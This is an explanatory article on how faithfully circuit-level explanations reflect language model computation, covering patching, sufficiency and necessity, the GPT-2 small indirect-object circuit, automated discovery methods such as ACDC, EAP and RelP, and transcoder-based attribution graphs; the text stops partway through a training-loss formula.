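# How faithful circuit-level explanations of language model decisions are to the underlying computation

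## What would make a circuit a faithful explanation of a model's decision?

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computation inside AI models, a circuit is a small part of a model's network that researchers isolate and propose as the explanation of something the model does, such as answering "yes" instead of "no". A circuit is a faithful explanation to the extent that it matches what the model computes. This match is hard to check because researchers can read every number that passes through the network but have no independent account, in human terms, of what those numbers do. They therefore test a circuit indirectly, mostly by interfering with the network and watching the output.

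### From text to a binary decision

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers called its embedding. At each token's position, the model keeps a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Each layer then updates this total using attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. MLP blocks, each with thousands of simple units called neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Both take the running total as input and add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the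 model turns the total at the final position into logits, a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce that token next.

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component added to it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the embedding plus the output of every attention layer and MLP block so far. Their sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, comes close to multiplying all contributions by a common factor.

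The same picture can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from one component to a later one whenever the earlier one's output can become part of the later one's input. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is claimed to be responsible for a behaviour. The size of the full graph depends on what counts as a node. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with two to four billion parameters. These models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were single neurons.

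A model's binary decision is whichever of two outputs has the higher logit. The sign of the logit difference, which is one logit minus the other, therefore gives the decision. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the best-known case in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. If a sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's by 3.56 on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because words other than the two names also received some probability. The logit difference doesn't account for those words.

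Another advantage of logit difference over probability is that a component's direct effect on it is roughly a fixed amount, because components add to the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to one logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the other components had already made it.

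### Why agreement on the decision is a weak test

In an invented example, a model answers the prompt "Is Lyon in France?" with a logit difference of 2.0 in favour of "yes" over "no". If these are the only two options, a difference of *d* gives "yes" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), which here is 88%. Two research teams each propose a circuit for this answer and run it with the rest of the model disabled.

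| | Logit difference | Probability of "yes" between the two | Decision | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.0 | 88% | yes | 100% |
| One team's circuit | 1.5 | 82% | yes | 75% |
| The other team's circuit | 0.1 | 52% | yes | 5% |

Both circuits reach the model's decision, but one has almost nothing to do with why the model reached it. Any slight bias towards "yes", including a general tendency to agree, would have produced the same answer, and a circuit biased at random towards "yes" or "no" would match the model's answer half the time.

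The last column is a simple faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives the usual formula. It needs a corrupted prompt, which is a minimally changed version of the original, or clean, prompt for which the right answer differs or does not exist. The score is the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, divided by the same change in the full model. The table assumes a corrupted prompt about a made-up town, on which the model leans neither way and the difference is zero. If the corrupted prompt were instead "Is Lyon in Spain?", with a difference of −2.0, the same two circuits would score 87.5% and 52.5%, so the percentage means little without knowing which corrupted prompt was used.

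Comparing only the decisions can also be too harsh. If the full model's difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is −0.1, they give different answers even though they compute nearly the same number. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about answers in general, noting that a small change near the boundary flips the answer, while a large change far from it may not.

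Agreement is stronger evidence when it holds over many prompts that the researchers did not use to find the circuit, and Geng and colleagues use it this way, as a check on other scores. Even then, it is a more lenient measure than logit difference. In their tests, the published circuit for the two-name task matched the full model's answers 99.00% of the time. Wang and colleagues, who found that circuit in GPT-2 small, had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's average logit difference. The two teams disabled the rest of the model by different methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap like this is expected because a circuit can lose an eighth of the logit difference and still almost always give the same answer as the model.

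### Ablation and patching

Researchers disable part of a model by overwriting its activity while the model runs, which is called ablation. The new value may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the part's value on a different prompt. The last of these is called patching. Suppose one attention head adds 0.6 to the "yes" side on the Lyon prompt and nothing on the prompt about the made-up town. A patching experiment on that head goes as follows.

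1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
3. Let all later components compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Read off the new logit difference.

If nothing later in the network reacts to the change, the difference falls from 2.0 to 1.4. The head therefore contributed 0.6, or 30% of the total. The answer is still "yes", so a researcher who recorded only decisions would conclude that the head does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this error and of the opposite one, in which many components contribute but the one that happens to push the total past the threshold appears solely responsible for the decision.

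The choice of the new value matters. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) justifies taking values from another prompt on the grounds that both zeros and averages push the model too far from any activity that could really occur in it.

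Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden. Swapping activity between them finds components that deal with the person but misses components that register the answer is a country, because both prompts need them equally. In the Lyon example, patching would miss whatever part of the model recognises a yes-or-no question. A circuit found this way therefore explains only why the model leans to "yes" on one prompt and not on the other.

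To run a circuit "alone", researchers patch or ablate everything outside it. The model's other components stay in place, but their values are frozen or taken from other inputs, and the circuit's components receive those values as input. Geng and colleagues call the result context distortion. The circuit is tested under conditions that never occur in the intact model, and a good score may partly reflect how well it performs under those conditions.

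### Sufficient, necessary, complete, minimal

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated. Barez and colleagues measure both as fractions of the full model's behaviour. Sufficiency is the fraction that remains when only the circuit is active, and necessity is the fraction lost when the circuit is ablated. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. For example, a model might have only two paths to the answer, A and B, with a circuit that contains only A. If the paths form an OR gate, either one produces the full difference of 2.0, so A is sufficient but not necessary. If they form an AND gate, the output needs both, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If their effects simply add, each path contributes 1.0, so A's sufficiency and necessity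 are both one half.

| What the researcher removes | OR gate | AND gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Path B (A runs alone) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Path A (B runs alone) | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Path A has 100% sufficiency and zero necessity in the OR gate, and the reverse in the AND gate. A team that tested the OR model only for sufficiency could publish path A as the whole explanation with a perfect score, and another team could do the same with path B. A team that tested the OR model only for necessity, one path at a time, would find neither path.

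Such redundancy occurs in real models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, treats it as the standard reason why activity can be enough to restore an answer without being needed for it, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) identifies OR gates, AND gates and sums ("ADDER gates") within the two-name task. Wang and colleagues encountered redundancy unexpectedly. They had identified three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, which they called Name Mover Heads. When they knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name had taken over. Heimersheim and Nanda add that such backups tend to make up for only part of the loss, around 70% in one study they cite, so ablating a component usually still has a visible effect, but one that understates the component's importance.

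This experience led Wang and colleagues to require more than a good faithfulness score. Their completeness criterion requires the circuit and the full model to have similar logit differences after any set of the circuit's components is removed from both. Path A in the OR gate fails this test because removing A leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0, while the model still has B and gives 2.0. (Barez and colleagues use "completeness" to mean the amount of behaviour that the identified parts account for.) Minimality excludes unnecessary components. Every component must make a real difference to the circuit's output, if necessary after some others have been removed. Path B passes because the output depends entirely on B once A is removed.

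Nobody can check completeness fully, because the number of possible sets of heads to remove grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole classes of heads, and their 26-head circuit did well on both. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also built a simpler circuit for comparison. It came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46, but random removals easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. It may have matched the model so closely partly because it left out two heads that push against the right name, and omitting such heads makes a partial circuit look stronger than it is.

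A second version of sufficiency is even easier to satisfy. A researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores a single component to its clean value, rather than ablating everything outside the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its clean value already reflects everything computed before it. The head is just as necessary, but this experiment does not reveal it.

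### Same output, same reactions, same steps

Calling a circuit faithful can mean several things. The weakest claim is that it gives the same output as the model. A stronger claim is that it also responds as the model does when researchers intervene on both. The strongest, called mechanistic faithfulness, is that it goes through the same intermediate steps as the model.

Two programs can make the same decision by different steps. For example, there are two ways to decide whether the whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to more than 50. One program adds them in turn, and the other multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result. Both reach the same total and decision for every *n* (the total is 55 when *n* is 10), so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. Interventions may not distinguish them either, because both programs respond the same way if a researcher changes *n* partway or overwrites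 the finished total. The difference appears only when the researcher changes a partial sum, which only the first program computes. A claim that a circuit and a model respond alike to interventions is therefore only as strong as the choice of interventions, and researchers need a guess about the model's steps to know where to intervene.

Several existing tests are of this middle kind. One is completeness, which uses removal as the intervention. Barez and colleagues describe two that go further. An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis that some activity represents a particular variable, such as which name occurs twice. The researcher swaps in the activity from another prompt and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces activity with activity from prompts that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the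 behaviour stays the same.

A circuit cut from the model's own components runs on the model's own weights, but it may not take the model's steps, because its surroundings have changed and a parallel path may be missing. The researchers' description of each part ("this head copies names") is a further claim that output scores don't test. The problem is sharper for a second kind of circuit, built from the parts of a replacement model, in which newly trained networks stand in for the MLP blocks. According to a 2025 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, such a replacement can match the model's outputs and still work by a different mechanism. The note also gives a reason to think this difference is limited, which is that the replacement has to reproduce the model's internal state after each step. By analogy, two sorting algorithms whose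 memory had to match after every operation would probably have to be the same algorithm. This is a reason to check intermediate states wherever possible, although the note adds that clear counterexamples can still be built.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two properties of explanations that the literature had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than no explanation.

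Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Showing that explanations improve people's work doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

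Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, apply this definition to the explanations that language models write for their own answers. They asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, and looked for that step (Ingmar Bergman) in the model's internal activity. When Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model, answered correctly, the middle step named in its explanation was detectable inside the model in 68.8% of cases. The detector may have missed the step in some of the other cases, but a correct answer with a fluent explanation still did not guarantee that the model had taken the step it described.

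Circuits seem more likely to be faithful than self-written explanations because they come from the computation itself. But they can also persuade for the wrong reasons, since a diagram with two dozen labelled parts and arrows is easy to believe. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice in the field rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. Scoring circuits by their output also relies on a hidden premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg list among the assumptions behind existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The OR gate and the two adding programs are counterexamples. Comparing outputs can therefore rule out a circuit but can't by itself establish that one is faithful.

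Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree. Any explanation short of the full computation is an approximation, so a critic can always find an input on which it departs from the model. They therefore call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. Circuit researchers have adopted part of this proposal. They measure how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output, as with the 87% reported for GPT-2 small on sentences with two names. That figure is not the share of the explanation's steps that are right. Measuring that would require a known mechanism to compare against, which researchers seldom have outside specially built models.

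## How is a circuit found among the model's own parts?

Researchers find most circuits by elimination. They choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide whether the nodes will be attention heads, MLP blocks or single neurons, and then patch parts of the model to see which ones the behaviour doesn't depend on. Wang and colleagues did this largely by hand for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Later researchers automated the search, first by patching every edge one at a time and then by estimating the effects of patching from a few model runs. The estimates take little compute but can miss parts that matter, so different methods can give different circuits for the same behaviour.

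### Clean and corrupted prompts

Patching finds only what differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt, so the search starts with choosing the two. In the two-name task, known as indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt starts with "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the decision is between "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues corrupted it by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". This removes both the original names and the repetition of one of them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changed only the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) swapped the roles of the two names, so that "John" becomes the right answer. This corrupted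 prompt still has a repeated name, so patching with it cannot reveal a component that detects only that some name occurs twice.

The two prompts also have to line up token by token, so that researchers can move activity from a position in one to the same position in the other. Wang and colleagues therefore built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and used only names, places and objects that are one token long.

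Hanna and colleagues used the same design for a choice between "he" and "she". Their clean prompts mention a profession that people associate with one gender, as in "The nurse said that", and the corrupted version replaces "nurse" with "man". Another common test, Greater-Than, has more than two possible answers. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the measure is the total probability of the valid endings (42 to 99) minus that of the invalid ones. In the corrupted prompt, the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending is valid, including low numbers.

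### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that GPT-2 small solves the task in three steps: it identifies the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They worked backwards from the output to look for the attention heads that carry out these steps.

Patching a whole head measures its total effect, including its effects through later heads. To isolate a single route, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which uses four runs to test the direct connection from one head (the sender) to a later part of the model (the receiver).

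1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activity.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save its activity.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender's output set to its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. Save the input that now reaches the receiver.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more, give the receiver the saved input, and let everything after it compute as usual.

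If the logit difference falls in the last run, the direct route matters. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that later researchers extended the method to any number of paths.

With the output as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and three of them, called Name Movers, clearly favoured the right name. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest weights. The Name Movers gave the right name an average weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover attending to a single name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then made the Name Movers the receivers, found the heads that control which tokens the Name Movers attend to, and continued in the same way towards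 the input. This gave them 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
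| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they look at |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Mostly take over the copying when researchers disable the Name Movers |

Wang and colleagues tested an intermediate step, the S-Inhibition Heads ("S" stands for the subject, here John). They suspected that these heads pass on which name occurs twice and where it first occurred, so they patched in the heads' outputs from prompts where one or both pieces of information pointed to the wrong name. The average logit difference, normally 3.55, fell to 1.77 when the name was wrong, to −0.99 when the position was wrong and to −3.16 when both were. A wrong position was enough to reverse the average decision, while a wrong name only weakened it. The model therefore seems to discard the repeated name mainly by its place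 in the sentence, which the three-step description leaves out.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would confuse the model. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John hands over the milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This supports the circuit, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without it.

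Their account covers only attention heads. They left the MLP blocks running while studying the heads, but the model could no longer do the task when they ablated every MLP block after the first. The 26 heads are therefore not a complete mechanism, even if every label in the table is right.

IOI has since become a standard test case. Researchers have used it to check automated methods, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies it to a non-transformer architecture. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to IOI in GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token and there is earlier work to compare with. It reports about 80% accuracy, far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues, probably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

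The IOI circuit is so well known that language models can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description by GPT-5 that names the main groups of heads but attributes the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also says that the S-Inhibition Heads lower the repeated name's logit directly, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the Name Movers. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may be recalling it from training data, so IOI is a poor test of whether such agents can find circuits by experiment.

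### Testing every edge

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the full graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each node, it does the following for every incoming edge.

1. Replace the edge's activity with its value on the corrupted prompt.
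2. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
3. If the replacement has raised the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. ACDC tests each edge once, and each test requires a separate run of the model over the prompts. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges between the heads, MLP blocks, input and output of GPT-2 small, so the search is slow even for a small model. Larger models have more edges, and each run takes longer.

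On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit. Other results were less stable. Conmy and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the measure and the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which ACDC tested the edges. Order can matter when paths are redundant. In an OR gate, where either path is enough, ACDC can remove the path it tests first because the other still works, but it must then keep the other.

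ACDC also tended to miss the Negative Name Mover Heads. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the measure, ACDC did not recover these heads, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits used to check the algorithm probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones. ACDC can identify which edges matter, but researchers still have to work out what information those edges carry.

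### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching avoids the separate run for each edge. It uses the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each activity inside the model. A backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, gives all these slopes at once. Multiplying a slope by the difference between the corrupted and clean activity gives an estimate of what patching would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

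EAP(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean prompt s and on the corrupted prompt, L is a loss such as the negative of the logit difference, and ∇ᵥL(s) is the slope of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The score approximates how much patching that edge alone would raise the loss, and so lower the logit difference. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, so that they include parts that push against the answer.

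EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks that Syed and colleagues tried, even though it approximated real patching poorly. For a small model completing Python documentation, EAP's scores and those from real patching had an R² of only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

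A slope at one point can mislead when the output responds unevenly to an edge's activity. In the Lyon example, the logit difference is 2.0 on the clean prompt and zero on the corrupted one. Suppose three edges, A, B and C, lead to different components and account for the whole difference, and each edge's activity is a single number. All three activities are zero on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt, A and B each have an activity of 1, and their effects are proportional to it. C has an activity of 5, but its effect levels off. Its first 2.5 units add 0.40 each to the logit difference and the rest add only 0.02 each, so C contributes 2.5 × 0.40 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 1.05.

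| Edge | Clean activity | Slope at the clean prompt | Fall when really patched | EAP estimate | EAP-IG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 5 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

Edge C matters most, but EAP ranks it last because the slope is almost zero at the clean prompt. The top two edges by EAP are A and B, which together give a logit difference of 0.95, less than half of the model's.

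Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a model. EAP-IG averages the slope over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m

In this formula, z and z′ without a subscript are the input embeddings of the two prompts, zᵥ is v's input, and m is the number of steps. Suppose in the example that C's activity rises in proportion to the blend. With five steps it is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the slopes are 0.40, 0.40, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The average slope is 0.172, so the estimate is 5 × 0.172 = 0.86. C now ranks first, and the top two edges, C and A, give a logit difference of 1.65. The estimate is still below the true 1.05, but more steps would bring it closer. In a real model the estimate may not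 be exact even with many steps, because the blending happens at the input and activity deeper in the network does not usually change in a straight line.

EAP-IG needs a gradient at each of its m steps, so it takes about m times as much compute as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which still takes far less compute than patching thousands of edges. The averaging also makes KL divergence usable. At the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every edge and EAP cannot rank them.

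On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was widest where EAP missed something essential. On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet *are*"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task needs. Both estimates fell short on IOI, where circuits from real patching scores soon exceeded a faithfulness score of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. Hanna and colleagues also found that EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller than EAP's. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few dozen most important edges correctly.

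### Relevance patching and learned masks

Like EAP, relevance patching (RelP) takes little compute and multiplies the change in activity by a coefficient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced EAP's coefficient, the slope, with one determined by rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts at the output and divides credit for it among the parts of each earlier layer. One rule treats a nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, its output divided by its input. For edge C this number is 1.05 / 5 = 0.21, so the estimate is 5 × 0.21 = 1.05. This is exactly right because the corrupted activity is zero, but in general RelP is also an approximation.

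Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with real patching, and RelP had 0.956. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. The comparison scored components, not the edges between them, so it does not show that RelP would recover the connections of the IOI circuit. Another of the listed rules holds attention weights fixed, so an estimate that uses it leaves out any effect a component has by changing which tokens a later head attends to, which is how the S-Inhibition Heads are thought to work.

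Researchers can also find a circuit by training a mask, which assigns an adjustable number to each component. At 1 the component keeps its clean activity, at 0 it receives its corrupted activity, and in between it receives a blend. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the model's weights, to keep the output close to the full model's while switching off as many components as possible. The researchers then round every number to 0 or 1, and the components at 1 form the circuit. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method, Subnetwork Probing, to work this way.

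Training a mask evaluates components together, which helps with redundancy. In an OR gate, switching off both paths removes the answer, so training favors keeping one path but not the second, and the circuit may still be incomplete. Training also needs many forward and backward passes, and Conmy and colleagues found signs that it can produce circuits that do not exist in the model.

### Circuits that distinguish positions

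Wang and colleagues specified where in the sentence each head acts. A Duplicate Token Head matters at the second "John", for example, and a Name Mover at the last word. Later automated methods usually dropped this information and included an edge either at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two resulting errors. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the scores sum to zero and the edge looks irrelevant. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

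Both errors occur in practice. Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with and without cancellation between positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. When they applied the same ranking method to different samples of prompts, only 3.9% differed. The second error changed 17.5% of the top 1%.

Haklay and colleagues' method, PEAP, scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges for the information that attention heads carry between positions. This makes the graph much larger, with an average of about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small on IOI and more than 25 million for Meta's open model Llama-3-8B. To combine scores from sentences of different lengths, they divide every prompt into the same ordered list of labelled spans, called a schema, so that "War" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject of their sentences. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet,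 wrote and applied some of the schemas. These gave circuits about as faithful as those from schemas designed by people, but only when Claude was given information about which tokens most affected the model under study.

On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. On IOI, they also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes in both models. Part of the size difference arises because a position-blind circuit has to include each chosen edge at every position, even where it isn't needed. The main comparison counted how often the circuit and the model gave the same top answer, which is a lenient measure of faithfulness.

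The method in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) can also locate heads at particular positions, but without gradients. It splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, and carries both forward through the layers. It took seconds in cases where ACDC often took hours.

Haklay and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on a choice between two professions. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model has to complete a statement about whom "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor", but on prompts of this type the model gave the stereotyped answer, here "nurse", 64.8% of the time. The researchers searched for a circuit using only the prompts that produced this mistake. Small circuits often gave the correct answer instead,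 so a circuit that is too small can make the model look less biased than it is. The biased answer became more common as the researchers added edges, and they suggest that some components support both answers.

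## How does an attribution graph trace a decision?

An attribution graph traces one output on one prompt back to the words of the prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activity that often match a concept people can name, such as French cities. Researchers find features by training a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks. They then replace the blocks with this network and calculate how much each feature added to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) sets out the method, using a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

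### From neurons to features

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks show which parts of a model matter for a task, but each part also does other things. For example, the Name Mover Heads copy names on prompts about Mary and John, but we can infer little from this about what they do on other text. Single neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that neurons often have nonzero activity, so it is hard to tell when one is really in use.

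The first widely used remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the model's activity at one place as a sum of a few features from a large set. Sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts, but they make it hard to trace the steps between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A researcher following the feature through an MLP block would have to account for all of them. Patching can measure a feature's effect on one prompt, but the result may not hold on another.

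Dunefsky and colleagues instead used a transcoder, which predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output when active. The direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token is the first feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the second feature's encoder vector. Only the activation depends on the prompt, so the weights alone can reveal something about a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

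Transcoder features were no harder to understand than sparse autoencoder features in a blind test on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model. Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads from one layer but can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. At layer ℓ, the CLT calculates

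a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is the encoder and a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The decoder D(k→ℓ) turns the activations at layer k into a contribution to layer ℓ, and the sum of these contributions, ŷ(ℓ), is the CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output y(ℓ).

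Training minimises a loss with two parts:

Loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

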